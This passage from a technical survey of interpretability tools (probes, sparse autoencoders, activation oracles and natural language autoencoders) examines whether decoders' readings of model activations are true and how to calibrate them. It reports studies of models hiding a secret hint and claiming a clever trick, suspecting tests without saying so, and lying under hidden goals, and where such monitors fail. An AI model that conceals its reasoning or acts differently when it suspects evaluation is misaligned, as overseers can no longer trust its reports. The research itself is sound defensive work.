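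Researchers can also test a description with SAE features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 had a larger estimated contribution than one for numbers ending in 92, which is consistent with the descriptions. Gradients only approximate a feature's effect, however, and the features with the highest gradients in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment changed few answers.

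### Predictive Concept Decoders

A question-answering decoder normally receives the whole activation, so its answer could depend on any part of it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the decoder receives. Their encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and converts them back into a vector:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

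The decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives a′ and a question, but not the original activation a. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to select concepts that are useful for many different questions.

This design resembles a TopK SAE but has a different training goal. Huang and colleagues split passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first two parts, and the encoder processed its layer-15 activations for the second. The decoder then had to predict the third part, so the concepts needed to preserve information that helps with prediction rather than reconstruct the activation. After this training, which used 72 million tokens, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model had assumed about its user.

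They compared it with a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations and was trained on the same data. The two were about equally accurate on questions about age and gender, which they had left out of the question training. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary SAE gave poor results, so training the concepts together with the decoder seems to matter.

The effect of the 16-concept limit varied between tasks:

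- **Jailbreaks.** Huang and colleagues checked whether the decoder could tell that the target model was about to give dangerous instructions. When the request was disguised as a dream, it could in 50 percent of cases, compared with under 30 percent for LatentQA and for asking the target model. With a more complicated disguise, removing the limit more than tripled the success rate.
- **Secret hints.** The target model received the answer to a question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". The decoder was best at revealing this without the limit, with LatentQA close behind. The target model itself tended to claim that it had used a clever trick.
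- **Injected concepts.** The researchers added a vector for a concept to the target model's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA did, although the labels of an ordinary SAE's features matched the injected concepts better than those of the new encoder.

Users can check an answer against the concepts. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the decoder was asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, its answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts.

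Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support for the decoder's answer, but the support is weak. The label also lists full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many requests that have nothing to do with the law. Measuring how often it is active on harmless requests would help check this. Even if the target model represents legal risk, that may not be why it refused.

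There is better evidence about why Llama often gives 9.11 as greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error. The evidence that dates affect the model's answer comes from that intervention, which didn't involve the decoder.

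Much of the path from activation to answer remains hidden. The limit of 16 applies to each token, so the decoder can receive up to 560 concept strengths from a 35-token message. The list shows which concepts were available to the decoder but not which ones it used, and a full language model still turns the list into an answer. Language models also wrote the concept labels, some of which are hard to connect to the question. In one example, the target model had been told that its user was male, and the concepts Huang and colleagues listed as relevant had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

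Two interventions would test an answer more directly. The first is to remove a concept from the list and repeat the question, which would show whether the decoder's answer depends on that concept. The second is to ablate the corresponding direction in the target model, which would show whether the model's behaviour also depends on it. If the answer about legal liability disappeared after the first intervention but Llama still refused after the second, the concept would explain the decoder's answer but not Llama's refusal.

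## Checking whether a decoder's answer is true and comes from the activation

A probe's errors are wrong scores, and anyone with labelled examples can count them. A sparse dictionary misleads through a bad label or a missing feature. A decoder's errors are harder to spot because they are fluent sentences that read like correct ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a question-answering decoder about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

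Checking whether a decoder's answer is true requires a different test from checking whether it comes from the activation. A decoder asked "Is the user a nurse?" can give a true answer by taking "nurse" from the question, and a description that draws on the activation can still contain false details, such as the two children in the ward example.

### Answers the decoder could give without the target model

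Suppose someone saves the activations for "The lecture was about Marie Curie" and asks a decoder which country the person in the text came from. If the target model has recalled that Curie came from Poland, the decoder may read this from the activations. But it could also recover only her name, which is called text inversion, and give the same answer from its own knowledge. Most decoders start as copies of the target model, so they contain nearly all the same knowledge.

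In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether decoders reveal anything beyond the input text. They call information privileged if people can get it by looking inside a model but not by prompting it. They studied Patchscopes and a decoder trained on LatentQA's data, but not Activation Oracles or NLAs. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model answered the same questions from the input text alone.

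| Method | Input | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Activations of every token | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary copy of the model | Text only | 64% | 68% |

The text-only copy did at least as well as either decoder, so a high score on these questions is no evidence that a decoder has learned anything about the target model beyond that model's input.

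Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion could account for the decoder's success. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, and its accuracy also averaged 64 percent, even though the rebuilt texts were imperfect. The LatentQA decoder could have worked in the same way, but this result doesn't prove that it did.

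A decoder from a different model family would make it easier to separate the decoder's knowledge from the target model's. But when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy was between 0 and 20 percent on every kind of fact.

### Facts that only the target model knows

A stricter test uses facts that the decoder could not get from the text or its own training. Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset for this test. It describes invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then tested whether decoders without this training could read the facts from the target model's activations.

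The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for three versions of the dataset.

| Version | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the background that the name suggests | 32.7% | 22.7% | 15.2% |
| Same attributes, shuffled among the people | 3.5% | 11.8% | 1.2% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the original version, a decoder could do well by guessing that someone with an Italian name likes Italian food. Shuffling the attributes made such guesses useless, and the LatentQA decoder's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Patchscopes did better on the shuffled version, probably because it gives one answer for each of the decoder's 32 layers and counts as correct if any of them is right. There are few popular sports and board games, so one of the 32 answers will sometimes be right by chance.

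Two further results suggest that the decoders relied on their own knowledge. When they read activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, their answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues also taught the decoder invented facts about people the target model knew nothing about. The LatentQA decoder then gave those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

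The low scores on invented facts may also have arisen because the target model learned a person's favourite food without representing it at the layers and tokens that the decoders read. On a larger version of the dataset, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time, even though it had at most ten options to choose from. The facts were evidently hard to read with any of these methods, so a decoder's failure doesn't show that it ignores activations.

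Broader training seems to help, since the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained could recover some fine-tuned facts. Their Taboo test, a similar control, uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each with a different secret word that appears in neither the prompts nor the training data. An oracle that starts from the original Gemma has no other information about which copy has which word, so if it names the right words more often than chance, it must be getting them from the activations.

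These results are limited, partly because narrow fine-tuning can leave an unusually obvious trace in activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this by making 90 percent of the Taboo training data ordinary chat, but the copies still differ from a model with a secret that emerged in normal training. In another of their tests, the target model's prompt contains hidden instructions encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). An oracle could in principle pass that test by recovering the encoded text and decoding it. Most importantly, success on these tests doesn't show where an oracle's answer to a new question came from, because an oracle that can read facts from activations may still guess.

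### Same words, different activations

An auditor can also change the activation while keeping the question and the nearby words the same. If the decoder's answer should change but doesn't, it probably didn't come from the activation.

The researchers who posed the frying-pan riddle tried this on the oracle for Qwen3-32B. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and the other lacking a figure needed to solve it. In the model's reasoning about them, they found 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in either case. They gave the oracle the activations of these fragments and asked whether information was missing. In 53 of the 54 cases, it gave the same classification for both versions. It never identified the missing information, and it reported something missing in 59 percent of the cases where nothing was. A probe trained on the same activations would help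 show whether they contained the difference.

In another test, they edited the model's reasoning shortly before the tokens that the oracle read. For instance, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared immediately before the tokens it read. In the 15 edited examples, every correct change in its answer repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. The oracle was responding to the activations, but it may have recovered only the nearby text from them.

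Removing the activations shows what the decoder can say without them. The researchers asked the oracle what Qwen was concealing about topics that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The oracle revealed the censored facts more readily when it received no activations. It had already learned these facts, and its training as a decoder seems to have made it less likely to withhold them. An ordinary copy of Qwen given the text of the conversation did about as well.

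An oracle can pick up information that a reader of the text would miss, though it often doesn't. In one experiment, the researchers steered Qwen weakly towards talking like a pirate, and its text hardly changed. A language model reading that text did not detect the change, but the oracle detected it from the activations.

Here is how someone could apply the three controls to the claim that the target model represents the writer of the ward message as a nurse.

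| Control | Procedure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only reader | Give an ordinary copy of the model the message and the question | Whether the text is enough to answer |
| Swapped activation | Ask the same question about a teacher's message that ends in the same words, then ask it with no activation | Whether the answer depends on the activation |
| Fact only in the weights | Teach the target model that an invented person is a nurse, then use a message that gives only her name | Whether the decoder can read what the target model has learned |

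If the text-only reader also answers "nurse", the decoder may still have read the target model's conclusion, but its answer isn't evidence that it did. If the decoder's answer changes with the activation, text inversion is still possible because the two messages differ earlier on. Asking about the fact in the weights rules out text inversion, but this tests the decoder in general rather than its answer about the ward message.

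*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* states that, in general, a method that reads both the text and the activations can do better than a reader of the text alone only on claims that the text leaves open. A decoder that receives only activations may do worse than the text reader on claims that the text settles, since an activation need not preserve every detail of the input.

### How often descriptions are false

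Readers can check a decoder's claims about the input against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions into claims and judge whether each was true. About 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent for named people or things and 24 percent for details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text.

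They also tried using the reconstructor to find false claims. If a claim is true, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy in individual texts to check a single claim reliably.

The released NLAs for open models seem to do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful a description is separately from how accurate it is. For usefulness, one language model was given only the description and answered questions about the original text or picked the text's true continuation from ten options. For accuracy, another model compared every claim in the description with the text.

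| Released NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Descriptions can therefore be useful even when most of their claims have no basis in the text. In one example, the text said that the performer Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

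The last column overstates how often the NLAs are wrong about activations. A correct claim that the target model plans to recommend an omelette would count as unsupported if the text doesn't mention one. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is accurate about the model's computation.

They also retrained NLAs for three open models to follow these changes over time. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". But unsupported claims and writing defects also increased, and an index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models. The studies used different target models and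 judges, and the index partly measures bad writing, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Why good reconstruction can coexist with false detail

The reconstruction loss does not penalize a false claim if the reconstructor has learned to decode it. For example, if the decoder writes "teacher" every time an activation represents a nurse, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the nurse activation from that word.

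Researchers tested whether training corrects such errors in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. They changed the Claude-written summaries that the NLA learned from in its warm start. In one version, each summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning eliminated this sentence from the descriptions within 100 rounds. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage throughout its summaries. After 100 rounds, 9 percent of descriptions mentioned the city, and after 200, 0.6 percent did. Descriptions have a length limit, so irrelevant remarks take up space that the verbalizer could use to help the reconstructor.

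False summaries had a more lasting effect. The table shows results from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* for an NLA that started from normal summaries and one that started from deliberately false ones.

| Summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

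Here "plausible" means that a language model judged the claim to be true of the text. The paper points out that nobody checked how reliable these judgments were. The experiment also used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. Even so, the two NLAs had nearly the same FVE but very different rates of plausible claims, so FVE evidently doesn't measure whether descriptions are true.

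A few accurate words may account for most of the FVE. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The researchers also trained an NLA using only the part of each normal summary that dealt with the final token, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims could also contribute if they vary consistently with the text. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history.

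Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this mathematically for the usual loss. If the activation h and the reconstruction u both have length 1, then

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h·u

Suppose a description fits several possible activations with mean μ. The average loss is 2 − 2μ·u, which is lowest when u points in the same direction as μ. The best possible loss is then 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on the mean.

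For example, there might be four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is zero, so the loss is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two, but the remaining two also have a mean of zero, so the loss is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true description that halved the possibilities.

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative called Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use "horizontal" to choose the right one. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, and unsupported claims grew less than in ordinary NLAs. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so training can still reward a false claim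 that helps the prediction.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Identification means matching a description to its activation. An auditor usually needs discrimination, which means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October 2026 draft, tests both on one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

The test uses the NLA's own reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, then picks the candidate whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the real activation. This favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer, and because the test compares descriptions with the activation, which a human reader would never see. For identification, the test compared the original description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations.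 For discrimination, it compared the original with copies in which another language model had changed one claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". These copies kept 96 to 98 percent of the original's tokens.

| Rival description | Share of comparisons won by the original |
|---|---|
| Description of another activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% |
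| Same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |

The 60.2 percent result comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, so the result is not clearly above chance. Changing two or four claims did not make the false versions clearly easier to reject. The experiment tested only one NLA, and others might do better or worse.

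The geometry explains why a changed claim matters so little. On average, the reconstruction from the original description is 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly 90 degrees, the new distance would be

arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

The error grew by only 0.06 degrees, the same as the average increase for descriptions with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

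A private code between the two halves of the NLA is unlikely to explain the result. When an outside model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1 percent of the way towards the one produced from an unrelated description.

A more serious weakness is that the experiment assumes the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 percent of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. If the original wrongly said "trademark", replacing it with "copyright" would swap one false claim for another, and there would be no reason to expect the original to win. The low score may therefore be partly due to false originals, not just the reconstructor's inability to detect false rivals. Repeating the test using only claims that people had checked against the conversation would separate these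 explanations.

The descriptions from Chalnev's decoder also reliably identified their activations but got names and sums wrong, so a high retrieval rate is weak evidence for any particular claim in a description.

### Claims that the text cannot settle

The most important claims in an audit are often about what the target model believes or intends, and there may be nothing in the text about either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect a belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They used conversations that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to think it was being tested.

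The NLA's output suggested that Opus suspected a test in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 actual evaluations, and in seven of those ten Opus never openly mentioned a test. Steering Opus towards the idea of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the rate on all six. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic never raised the rate, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise.

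*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use, but questions whether it is a belief. A representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would differ in the same way. The paper raises a similar doubt about the experiment in which steering from "reward" to "penalty" made Opus give more odd numbers. The steering may have worked like an added instruction that even numbers carry a penalty, in which case the result doesn't show what Opus believed before.

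The paper's preferred standard is a test whose result doesn't depend on the explanation itself. In its example, from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the model's answer could have shown it. A good reconstruction doesn't provide this check, because the reconstructor learned from the verbalizer's own descriptions.

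*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes a test that would also exclude text inversion. Researchers would process the same conversation twice, steering the target model in a different direction each time, and check whether the decoder's descriptions can be matched to the correct runs. Because the text is identical, someone who read only the text would do no better than chance. They would still need to confirm by another method that the steering produced the intended internal state, and that the steered activations were similar enough to those the decoder was trained on.

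## Turning readings into probabilities

Even a method that passes these tests will sometimes be wrong. Someone deciding whether to act on a reading, for instance by blocking a conversation or delaying a model's release, needs to know how likely the reading is to be right, but none of the three methods reliably provides that probability.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose the nurse probe scores 100 messages from people whose jobs we know, and gives only three different scores.

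| Score | Messages | From nurses | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 10% |

A reliability diagram plots the score on one axis and the actual share on the other. If the probe is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here, the top two scores are each 20 percentage points too high, so the probe is overconfident. Real scores vary continuously, so researchers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width.

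The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |share_b − score_b|

For the nurse probe, this is 0.4×0.2 + 0.3×0.2 + 0.3×0 = 0.14. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score for one message and y is 1 if the writer is a nurse and 0 otherwise. It needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures.

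We can compare the original scores with two alternatives. One replaces each score with the actual share of nurses in its group, and the other gives every message 0.43, the overall share.

| Scores | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.211 |
| 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.183 |
| 0.43 for every message | 0.5 | 0 | 0.245 |

The correction leaves the AUC unchanged, so a method can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. A method that gives everyone the same score can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing nurses from anyone else. The Brier score penalises both faults.

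### Correcting a probe's scores

Logistic regression is prone to overconfidence when a probe has few training examples. If some weight vector w separates the two groups perfectly, training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging w, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights limits this but doesn't guarantee calibration.

Platt scaling corrects the scores afterwards. It takes the probe's raw score z and fits two numbers, a and c, on labelled examples that played no part in training:

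p = σ(a·z + c)

The ward message had z = 1.0, which gave a probability of 0.73. If the fit produces a = 0.5 and c = −0.8, the corrected value is σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43. A value of a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, while c moves all scores up or down. Temperature scaling is simpler because it only divides z by a constant. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing step function, but needs more examples.

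Scores also need correcting when a property is rarer in use than it was in training. The correction is easiest in odds, meaning p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the property in use) / (odds of the property in training)

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples gives a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If the property occurs once in 1,000 real cases, its odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent. The score would have to reach 0.999 for the probability to reach 50 percent.

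This calculation assumes that 0.9 was calibrated on the balanced data. It also assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same in use as in training, and that only their proportions have changed.

### When the inputs change

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested calibration across writing styles. They trained probes on four language models to judge whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. The training text was textbook prose, and the test text also included the same material rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual messages. Changing the style lowered the AUC by about 0.10 on average.

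The raw scores were poorly calibrated throughout, with a mean expected calibration error of 0.341 over the 16 combinations of model and style. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. For one model, the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so a change in base rate can't explain this variation.

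Platt scaling reduced the mean ECE to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues appear to have fitted these corrections separately for each style, so the figures don't show whether a correction fitted on textbook prose would work on clinical notes. They fitted each correction on only 100 examples and tested it on another 100. With 100 scores spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance, so much of the remaining error may be noise.

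A larger change can ruin a probe's probabilities. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes models that answer questions about videos for whether they have seen enough of the video to answer. The ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was 14 percent with the original threshold and 87 percent with a threshold chosen for the new data. The 87 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the probe still worked well. The original 14 percent could have come from a probe that gave nearly every case a high score when only 14 percent were positive, and in that case always answering "not yet" would have been 86 percent accurate.

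The paper also explains why the miscalibration is hard to repair without labels. One kind of label-free correction estimates the new base rate from the share of cases that the probe flags, but that share depends on the threshold that has stopped working. Temperature scaling can't improve accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because dividing z by a positive constant never changes its sign. A correction fitted on labelled examples helped when the base rate had changed but slightly reduced accuracy when it hadn't, and a user may not know whether it has changed.

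Rescaling can't repair a probe that has lost the ability to rank cases. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers on tasks they weren't trained on, although probes trained on each of those tasks still worked. The activations evidently still contained the information, but in a form that the transferred probes couldn't detect. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that such probes worked reasonably well on new datasets within a domain, particularly in mathematics, but not consistently across domains.

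### From a feature's strength to a probability

An SAE is trained to rebuild activations from feature strengths, so its training doesn't tie a strength of 2 to any particular probability that the feature's label is true. In the toy dictionary, the same activation gave "nurse" a strength of 2, 0.75 or 0, depending only on the sparsity setting. A label's detection score doesn't give that probability either, because it measures performance over a chosen set of passages.

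To get a probability from a reading's strength, you need to collect examples from the intended setting, label each by whether the claim is true of it, and fit a curve that predicts the label from the strength. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 messages for feature 18204, which is labelled "nursing".

| Strength | Messages | Written by a nurse | About hospital work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1% | 3% |
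| Above 0, up to 1 | 50 | 10% | 70% |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 30 | 40% | 90% |
| Above 3 | 20 | 60% | 95% |

The ward message, with a feature strength of 2, has a 40 percent chance of coming from a nurse and a 90 percent chance of being about hospital work. The probability depends on the claim as well as the feature, so a vague label such as "nursing" has to be replaced with a specific claim before anyone can fit a curve.

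A single Platt curve may fit badly, since most messages have a feature strength of exactly 0. These include nine of the 38 nurses in this sample, perhaps because a more specific feature has absorbed them. It would be safer to estimate the probability at 0 separately and fit a curve to the positive strengths. The fit applies only to one dictionary and one base rate. A user who combines several features has in effect trained another probe, with the same calibration problems.

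### Confidence in a decoder's answer

Karvonen and colleagues didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty. The obvious remedy is to prompt an oracle to rate its confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, compared this with four alternatives on the Taboo task, which has 20 secret words. They collected 6,000 answers per method from each of four oracles.

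The table gives the range over the four oracles. The AUC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
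| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |

The written numbers were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The fourth method uses the same question, but the oracle must choose one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". "Very high" was nearly always the most likely choice, but its exact probability helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

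The best method is to calculate the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words as an answer, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. When the oracle wrote freely instead, at least 98 percent of its wrong answers named none of the 20 words. It often wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues scored the candidates in these same cases, the right word came first 32 to 48 percent of the time.

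This method works only if the list contains the right answer, as it always did in their test. If the list leaves it out, the scores still add up to 1, so a wrong word may receive high confidence. An auditor can estimate this risk by removing known answers from the list and checking how confident the oracle remains.

Compiling the list of candidates can be the hardest part. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that proposes candidate phrases for an activation and ranks them by how well their directions match it. In one example, the model needs the concept "black hole" before it can complete a sentence with "event horizon". On five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of prompts when the researchers added it to the candidates, but for only 23 to 62 percent when the method had to propose it. The scores only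 rank the candidates, because the method discards the scale of its vectors.

An NLA's reconstructor can score rival descriptions. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports near-chance results when a single claim is altered, so the reconstructor's similarity scores can't yet be used as confidence in a single claim.

**The margin between two answers.** With two candidates, the score depends only on the difference between their log probabilities:

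m = log P("nurse") − log P("teacher")

σ(m) = P("nurse") / (P("nurse") + P("teacher"))

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* averages the margin over both orders of the options, which can cancel an oracle's preference for the last option. Suppose this preference adds 1.0 to the margin of the last option and the activation favours "nurse" by 0.6. The margin for "nurse" is then 1.6 for "Teacher or nurse?" and −0.4 for "Nurse or teacher?". The average is 0.6, so the bias cancels as long as it is the same size in both orders.

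The result, σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, is the share of the oracle's probability that goes to "nurse" when "teacher" is the only alternative. It is not a 65 percent chance that the answer is correct. Converting it to that chance requires fitting a and c on labelled examples, as with a probe.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a score of this kind to detect lies by models with hidden goals. The researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation and make the target model answer "Yes." An oracle then reads the model's activations, and its score for lying is P(No)/(P(Yes) + P(No)). The oracle always gave at least 99.7 percent of its probability to these two answers, so the score leaves out very little. But some oracles tend to answer "No" in general, which would raise every score. If that tendency were constant, the ranking would stay the same, but the scores would be misleading as probabilities.

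**Agreement across samples.** When there is no list of candidates, the software can randomly sample twenty answers to the same question and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers are "nurse", the confidence is 0.7. Ten samples gave most of the benefit in Torrielli and colleagues' tests.

Agreement depends partly on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the answers are. For the oracle on Qwen3.6-27B, the expected calibration error was 0.479 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.147 at 1.0 and 0.077 at 2.0, while accuracy fell only from 23 to 17 percent. At low temperatures, the oracle repeated the same wrong answer, so its high agreement overstated its accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few known cases, and found that five labelled secret words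 were enough.

Fitting a correction to labelled answers makes almost any method look calibrated on similar data. After Platt scaling on a random half of the answers from the Qwen3-8B oracle, even its written numbers had an ECE of 0.009. Their AUC was still close to 0.5, so the correction had mostly replaced them with the oracle's overall accuracy. Fitting on ten secret words and testing on the other ten was harder. The ECE of agreement at a temperature of 1.0 rose from 0.061 to 0.094 after Platt scaling, while that of candidate scoring fell from 0.076 to 0.040. A correction can therefore make calibration worse when the new secrets are easier or harder to read than the ones used to fit it.

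All of these answers were single words that software could mark as right or wrong. Open questions are harder because twenty samples might all say that "someone is asking for help", which is perfect agreement on an answer too vague to be useful. Ordinary language models provide some encouraging evidence about what happens when inputs change. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a confidence score based on agreement had an ECE of 0.08 when the language changed, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. Those models read text, so oracles, which read activations, could behave differently.

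An auditor can also vary the wording of the question or compare descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Torrielli and colleagues' agreement scores come from repeating the same question on the same activations, so their calibration figures don't apply to these variants. Changing the wording can expose answers that depend on phrasing, but not an error that the oracle makes under every wording. Descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so a claim that appears in four out of five isn't necessarily 80 percent likely to be true. The auditor would first have to check many such claims and find that about 80 percent of them are true.

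An auditor looking for an unknown problem may have no candidates or labelled cases. Torrielli and colleagues suggest using confidence only to decide which answers to check first. Both agreement at a temperature of 1.0 and the probability of the written word ranked answers better than chance on every oracle.

### Using a decoder to check a probe's alarms

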